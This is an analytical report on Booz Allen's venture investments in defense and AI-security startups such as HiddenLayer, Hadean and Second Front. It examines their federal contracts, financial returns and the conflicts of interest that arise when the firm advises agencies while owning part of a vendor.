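Hadean, the British company in the arm's portfolio, builds simulations for training and planning. A headquarters could use a digital wargame to test a supply route many times before sending any trucks, changing the weather or the enemy's position each time. The results depend on the simulation's assumptions. If the simulated enemy never jams radios, for example, a plan that depends on radio contact will look safer than it is.

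Hadean has more evidence of contracts than most of the young companies in the portfolio. In December 2024, it signed an agreement with the British Ministry of Defence worth up to $26.8 million, and training environments already use its technology, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen Ventures Invests in Hadean to Advance AI-Driven Military Wargaming*. In the United States, Hadean has "Awardable" status on the Tradewinds Solutions Marketplace, a Pentagon catalog of vetted products, which makes its software easier for agencies to buy but isn't a sale. Booz Allen said the investment would help Hadean set up an American business after the two companies' two-year partnership.

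### Getting software approved

Before a military unit can install a program on its network, someone responsible for the system has to grant an authority to operate, a formal decision that the system's security risks are acceptable. The developer adds and documents the required protections, such as access controls and activity logs, then fixes any problems assessors find when they test them. An agency may repeat some of this work even if another has already approved the product. A startup can therefore have a finished product and an interested customer but still be waiting for permission to use real military data.

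Second Front Systems tries to shorten the wait with Game Warden, a platform for preparing and hosting software. If the platform already provides protections such as secure servers, developers can focus on the ones specific to their program. In its announcement of Booz Allen Ventures' investment, Second Front Systems (2024) said contractors could also use Game Warden to test software with real mission data in a secure environment. Steve Escaravage, a Booz Allen executive, said delays in getting secure computing and authority to operate limited the government's ability to meet urgent needs. He promised "day one mission impact", but the announcement included no figures for how much time Game Warden saves.

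ConductorAI uses AI for document review. Many kinds of approval require staff to compare long documents with detailed rules. A language model can find the relevant passages quickly, but it can also overlook or misread a requirement, so an official still needs to check the result.

### Drones, sensors and networks

Booz Allen announced its investment in Firestorm Labs in 2025. The startup makes 3D-printed drones and xCell, a "factory-in-a-box" meant to produce parts near the battlefield within hours. Brian MacCarthy, who leads the venture arm, said at the time that the next air strike would use "lethal force printed on the edge", delivered by cheap drones that work without communications. Booz Allen did not explain in the announcement what decisions a human would make once such a drone lost contact.

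Hidden Level detects drones. According to C-UAS Hub, it was one of three runners-up to receive $100,000 in a Pentagon competition for low-cost sensors that drew 115 entries, and MatrixSpace won the top prize of $500,000. The Defense Innovation Unit said the winners could be considered for further contracts.

Two holdings, Corsha and Shift5, are closer to cybersecurity. Corsha checks identities to protect communications between machines, including industrial equipment. Shift5 collects data that can reveal cyberattacks as well as failing parts.

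Booz Allen also announced a 2026 investment in O-RAN Development Company (ODC), which builds AI into 5G and future 6G radio networks so they can process data close to where troops need it. ODC is not among the 20 holdings listed earlier, so it appears to be the venture arm's 21st. Its first projects with Booz Allen will be for defense, and sales to mobile phone operators may follow.

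## Do the investments serve Booz Allen's AI security work and its federal customers?

Booz Allen gives five main reasons for buying stakes in startups. It says the startups fill gaps in its own research and services, federal agencies get commercial technology sooner, and the startups gain access to federal buyers. It also wants to sell more products and less of its employees' labor, and to earn a return on its stakes. The public evidence is strongest for the return, though the gains are unrealized, and weakest for the claim that agencies get AI security tools sooner.

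In 2022, FedScoop reported that the fund would invest to gain a competitive advantage from new technology, rather than to raise cash by selling young companies. Even then, this fit poorly with Brian MacCarthy's hope for an evergreen fund, which would depend on such sales. On its current web page for the arm, Booz Allen names both aims, "financial returns and strategic alignment".

A startup that sells mostly to banks and airlines could make Booz Allen a good profit but add little to its federal work. Another startup could solve a problem for one small agency and never be worth much.

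### What HiddenLayer was meant to add

Booz Allen had an adversarial AI practice before it invested in HiddenLayer in 2023. Its machine learning researchers, led by chief scientist Edward Raff, have published on the subject since 2018. When it announced the investment, Booz Allen described research on whether computer vision models still work after an attacker slightly alters an image. It had also studied how attackers could manipulate tabular data to help Windows malware evade tools that watch how programs behave.

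The practice also sold services. In a risk and vulnerability assessment, specialists examine a client's AI system and report how someone could attack it. In managed detection and response, a contractor's staff monitor the client's systems continuously and respond to attacks as they happen.

Booz Allen proposed to combine these services with HiddenLayer's monitoring software. For example, if an agency used a model to find aircraft in satellite images, HiddenLayer's software might raise an alert when someone sent the model thousands of nearly identical images, which can be a way of searching for its blind spots. Booz Allen's analysts would then decide whether this was an attack and how to respond. This division of labor makes sense because about 77% of Booz Allen's employees report holding security clearances, and a young software company is unlikely to have many cleared analysts. Booz Allen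 also wanted to use HiddenLayer's software to protect its own AI deployments. It named no contract, agency or starting date for either plan.

The practice seems to have continued under a broader name. Matt Keating, who led the adversarial AI portfolio in 2023, was head of AI security by late 2024. In its 2026 annual report, Booz Allen says it builds "secure AI solutions", but it breaks down revenue only by contract type, customer type and whether it was the prime contractor or a subcontractor. So outsiders can't tell whether the AI security business has grown since the HiddenLayer deal.

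The cybersecurity products that Booz Allen now promotes most use AI to defend computer networks, while HiddenLayer defends the AI itself. Edwards (2026), in *Booz Allen Adds Vellox Ranger to AI Cyber Defense Suite*, describes a tool that models a customer's network, including its weak points, and combines that model with current information about attackers to write detection rules for the network. A related product, Vellox Reverser, automatically analyzes malware to work out what it does. An agency could sensibly buy both kinds of product, but Booz Allen built Vellox Ranger on its own software for AI agents, and Ranger doesn't appear to need HiddenLayer's technology.

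### Has Booz Allen delivered the startups' products?

No public contract appears to show Booz Allen supplying HiddenLayer's software to an agency. Such a contract could exist without being public, because intelligence agencies, which provided 17% of Booz Allen's revenue in the year to March 2026, rarely disclose which security tools they use. Still, three years is a long time without one example that the companies could publicize. In 2023, HiddenLayer's chief executive, Chris Sestito, called Booz Allen a "perfect partner for the next stage of our growth". When HiddenLayer announced its Series B in September 2026, it listed Booz Allen Ventures among the investors but mentioned no joint work.

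Booz Allen reports more joint work with other holdings. On its web page, it promotes work with Second Front to get software approved faster and lists an expanded partnership with SEEQC to integrate quantum software and hardware. Hadean was a partner before the investment. These cases support the claim that Booz Allen develops technology with its startups, but an agency benefits only once it uses the result. In its Hadean announcement, Booz Allen said that the tripling of the fund built on "the success of investments across portfolio companies". A count of products in use at agencies would make that claim easier to judge.

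The nearest thing to such a count is the total of more than 40 teaming agreements, or about two per company if all of them are with the 20 companies. A teaming agreement brings in no money by itself. The partners still have to win a bid and sign a subcontract, and the agency then has to fund work that needs the startup's product. Booz Allen reports winning 57% of the new contracts it competed for in the year to March 2026. If it had submitted one bid under each of 40 agreements and won at that rate, it would have about 23 contracts, some of which might give the startup very little to do. The web page has no figure for bids won or money paid to startups.

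### HiddenLayer's own federal work

HiddenLayer has won government work under its own name. Manne (2024), in *UB faculty part of partnership to accelerate AI security*, reported that it had won a $1.8 million contract from AFWERX, the Air Force's innovation arm, under a program that pays small companies to develop research with universities. HiddenLayer and its partner, the University at Buffalo, aimed to protect the military's most important AI models from attack and speed up commercial use of the technology. The contract was large for AFWERX, whose awards since 2019 averaged about $550,000. It is also the clearest of HiddenLayer's public federal awards, because both the amount and the project are stated.

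In December 2025, HiddenLayer (2025) announced a place on SHIELD, a Missile Defense Agency contract that supports the Golden Dome missile defense program. SHIELD is an indefinite-delivery, indefinite-quantity (IDIQ) contract, which sets the terms on which an agency may place orders later. Its $151 billion ceiling is the most the agency can spend with all the contract holders together. The contract has about 2,440 places, according to the Missile Defense Agency's *Notice of Awards* (2026). HiddenLayer has to compete for each order, and Booz Allen warns in its annual report that holders of such shared contracts have "no guarantee of work".

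A place on an IDIQ contract can still be valuable to a company that goes on to win orders under it. Booz Allen earned about 84% of its revenue in the year to March 2026 from such orders. HiddenLayer's place also lets it bid for missile defense work directly, without going through a larger contractor.

In August 2026, HiddenLayer joined Prometheus, an Energy Department project that applies AI to designing, licensing and running nuclear reactors (HiddenLayer, 2026). HiddenLayer is to help secure the project's AI systems. The department selected Prometheus for $60 million over three years, if Congress provides the money. That sum covers the whole project, which includes four national laboratories and more than 20 industry partners, and HiddenLayer did not disclose its share. The company may contribute more than it receives, since the team has raised more than $200 million in industry contributions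 toward the project's costs, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Genesis Mission funds AI innovation to speed up safe, affordable nuclear energy* (2026).

Booz Allen does not appear in any of these three announcements. HiddenLayer attributed its place on SHIELD to its past performance on federal contracts. Booz Allen may have helped in ways that were not made public, for example by introducing officials or explaining security rules. But HiddenLayer won its Air Force research contract within about eight months of the investment, apparently without a prime contractor, so the claim that startups need Booz Allen to reach federal buyers looks weak in its case.

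### From labor to products

When the fund began, MacCarthy said it would speed up Booz Allen's "services-to-solutions transformation". A consulting firm has to hire more people to sell more labor, but it can sell the same software many times.

Booz Allen's contract types give a rough test of this change. Under a cost-reimbursable contract, the agency pays the contractor's allowable costs, usually plus a fee. Under a time-and-materials contract, the agency pays an hourly rate plus the cost of materials. Products more often sell at a fixed price.

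| Period | Cost-reimbursable | Time-and-materials | Fixed-price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year to March 2024 | 55% | 24% | 21% |
| Year to March 2025 | 57% | 23% | 20% |
| Year to March 2026 | 59% | 22% | 19% |
| April to June 2026 | 57% | 22% | 21% |

The fixed-price share of revenue fell slightly over the three full years, whereas a move to products should raise it. The share then recovered in April to June 2026, rising above the 18% recorded in the same months of 2025. This is a crude test, because a fixed-price contract can pay for consultants and a startup's software can be one part of a large cost-reimbursable project. The share will also get harder to interpret, because the president ordered agencies on April 30, 2026 to use more fixed-price contracts, as Booz Allen notes in its quarterly report. It could therefore keep rising even if Booz Allen sold no more products than before.

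Booz Allen got most of its new products by building them itself or buying whole companies. It developed the Vellox tools in-house, and in April 2026 it acquired the cybersecurity company Defy Security for $235 million, more than the additional $200 million it committed to its venture arm in 2025. When Booz Allen takes a minority stake in a startup, the startup owns the software and collects the license fees unless the two companies agree otherwise, and Booz Allen earns money by installing and supporting the software.

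### What the stakes are worth

Booz Allen valued its investments at $90 million in March 2025 and $452 million in June 2026. Most of the increase is money the company paid into the two outside venture funds, so the total is a poor measure of how the startups are doing.

A better guide is the accounting category for shares that have no market price, in companies over which Booz Allen has no significant influence. Most of the startup stakes probably belong here. Booz Allen records these shares at the price it paid, then adjusts the value if a later deal, such as a funding round, sets a new price or if it decides the shares have lost value. These investments stood at $178 million on June 30, 2026, including $51 million of cumulative adjustments. That implies an original cost of about $127 million and a paper gain of about 40%.

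Part of this gain came between April and June 2026, when the category grew by $32 million. Booz Allen spent $88 million on strategic investments in those months, but the amount it still owed the two venture funds fell by $75 million, which leaves about $13 million for startups and anything else. The other $19 million or so of growth must have come mainly from higher valuations. That is close to the $18 million in net gains Booz Allen reported for the quarter, which includes a few other items. A higher share price in Scout AI's Series A, announced in April, could explain part of the increase.

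Booz Allen described the net gains on its investments as not material for the three years to March 2026. This mostly reflects the company's size, as its annual profits in that period were at least $600 million.

The 40% figure doesn't show that the AI security startups have done well. Booz Allen gives no breakdown by company, and the category may include its large stake in Shield AI. A large gain on one company could account for most of the $51 million. The method can also overstate a portfolio's value, because a stake in a startup that has raised no money for years may stay on the books at its purchase price. HiddenLayer's Series B came after June, so any change in the value of that stake would appear in later accounts. Until Booz Allen sells its shares, the gain is an estimate based on what they might sell for.

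### Would a partnership have been enough?

Booz Allen gets technology from many companies without owning part of them. In June 2026, it announced a partnership with OpenAI. Lyons-Burt (2026), in *Booz Allen Hamilton, OpenAI Team Up to Accelerate Secure AI*, reported that Booz Allen's engineers would get technical support, training and information about OpenAI's product plans. In return, OpenAI would learn how its models perform in government work. Smith (2026), in *Andesite, Booz Allen Partner on AI Security Operations*, reported that Booz Allen partnered in August with Andesite, whose software helps security staff investigate possible attacks. The reported terms of both deals cover technology and expertise and don't include a purchase of shares.

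The closest comparison with HiddenLayer is Protect AI, whose products Leidos, a large competing federal contractor, offers to agencies through a partnership, ExecutiveBiz (2025) reported. Protect AI's platform has a model scanner, a tool for simulated attacks and software that monitors language models in use, the same three layers of protection that HiddenLayer sells. Leidos apparently didn't need a stake in Protect AI to offer them. Agencies therefore had another way to get this kind of tool by April 2025, so even if Booz Allen sold HiddenLayer's software to an agency, the sale wouldn't show that the agency got such protection sooner.

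Owning shares lets Booz Allen profit if HiddenLayer becomes much more valuable, whereas a reseller earns only its margin on each sale. The investment also matters more to a young company than it would to OpenAI. A startup may need the money to adapt its product for classified networks, work it has to pay for before any agency buys. Owning shares could also persuade Booz Allen's managers to spend time on the startup.

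But Booz Allen was one of six investors in HiddenLayer's Series A, and its investment was probably a modest part of the round. Neither company has announced that Booz Allen has exclusive rights to the product. The OpenAI partnership also gives Booz Allen a limited advantage, since Leidos and Accenture's federal business have made their own agreements with OpenAI. The case for a stake is strongest when the money would help a startup build a government product that doesn't exist yet, and weaker when the software is already on sale.

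### Advising agencies while owning part of a vendor

Owning a stake in a startup also creates a potential conflict of interest when Booz Allen advises agencies. For example, it could assess the security of an agency's AI models and conclude that the agency needs a scanner, which is sold by a company Booz Allen partly owns.

This kind of situation is called an organizational conflict of interest in the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main rulebook for federal purchasing. A contractor has such a conflict when its other activities or relationships could keep it from giving impartial advice or give it an unfair advantage in a competition. The definition doesn't require misconduct or a minimum shareholding. Contracting officers, who sign contracts for an agency, have long had to look for these conflicts before an award and to avoid or reduce the serious ones.

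Three problems could arise with HiddenLayer:

- Booz Allen's assessors could favor HiddenLayer's scanner over a better or cheaper one, perhaps without meaning to.
- If Booz Allen helped to write the agency's requirements, it could include a feature that only HiddenLayer offers.
- While working inside the agency, its staff could see a rival's prices or test results and pass them on.

Booz Allen's direct financial incentive to recommend a startup it has invested in is probably small. Suppose it owned 2% of HiddenLayer and its advice led an agency to buy a $1 million annual subscription. If investors valued HiddenLayer at 15 times its annual revenue, the sale would add $15 million to the company's value and $300,000 to Booz Allen's stake. Booz Allen earns that much revenue in about 15 minutes. The startup's executive sponsor creates a stronger incentive, because the sponsor's job includes finding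 opportunities for the startup. Booz Allen may also earn fees for installing and running the scanner if the agency buys it.

Those fees would tempt Booz Allen just as much if it had only a partnership, as it does with Andesite, and the temptation is greater with Vellox because Booz Allen keeps all the revenue. Selling its shares in HiddenLayer would therefore leave much of the conflict in place. Minority stakes are harder for agencies to see, though. An agency can see that Vellox is a Booz Allen product, but an official comparing scanners may not know that Booz Allen owns part of HiddenLayer unless told.

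Contractors usually handle such conflicts by disclosing them, separating employees with a "firewall", or giving up certain work. A firewall can stop an adviser from passing a rival's prices to the venture team, but it does much less to prevent biased advice, because the company benefits whichever employee gives it. FedScoop described Booz Allen Ventures as a standalone unit, which helps limit the flow of information, but Booz Allen runs the whole company as a single profit center to encourage its teams to work together. Having another firm compare the products, or barring the adviser's affiliates from the resulting contract, is a better safeguard against biased advice.

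In its annual report, Booz Allen acknowledges that conflict rules may prevent it from competing for some contracts, or may require it to firewall employees or restrict their future work. This statement is about its government business in general, not HiddenLayer. No source appears to allege that Booz Allen has broken these rules in connection with a venture holding. The company discloses pending government audits and investigations, some involving procurement integrity, but it doesn't connect them with its investments and expects them to have no material effect.

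The government is rewriting the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) to make purchasing simpler and faster. It began the second phase of that work in June 2026, but had issued only some of the formal rules by the time of Booz Allen's quarterly report. Faster purchasing could help a startup like HiddenLayer sell directly to agencies, but it could also leave contracting officers with less time to ask whether the firm recommending a product owns part of the company that makes it.
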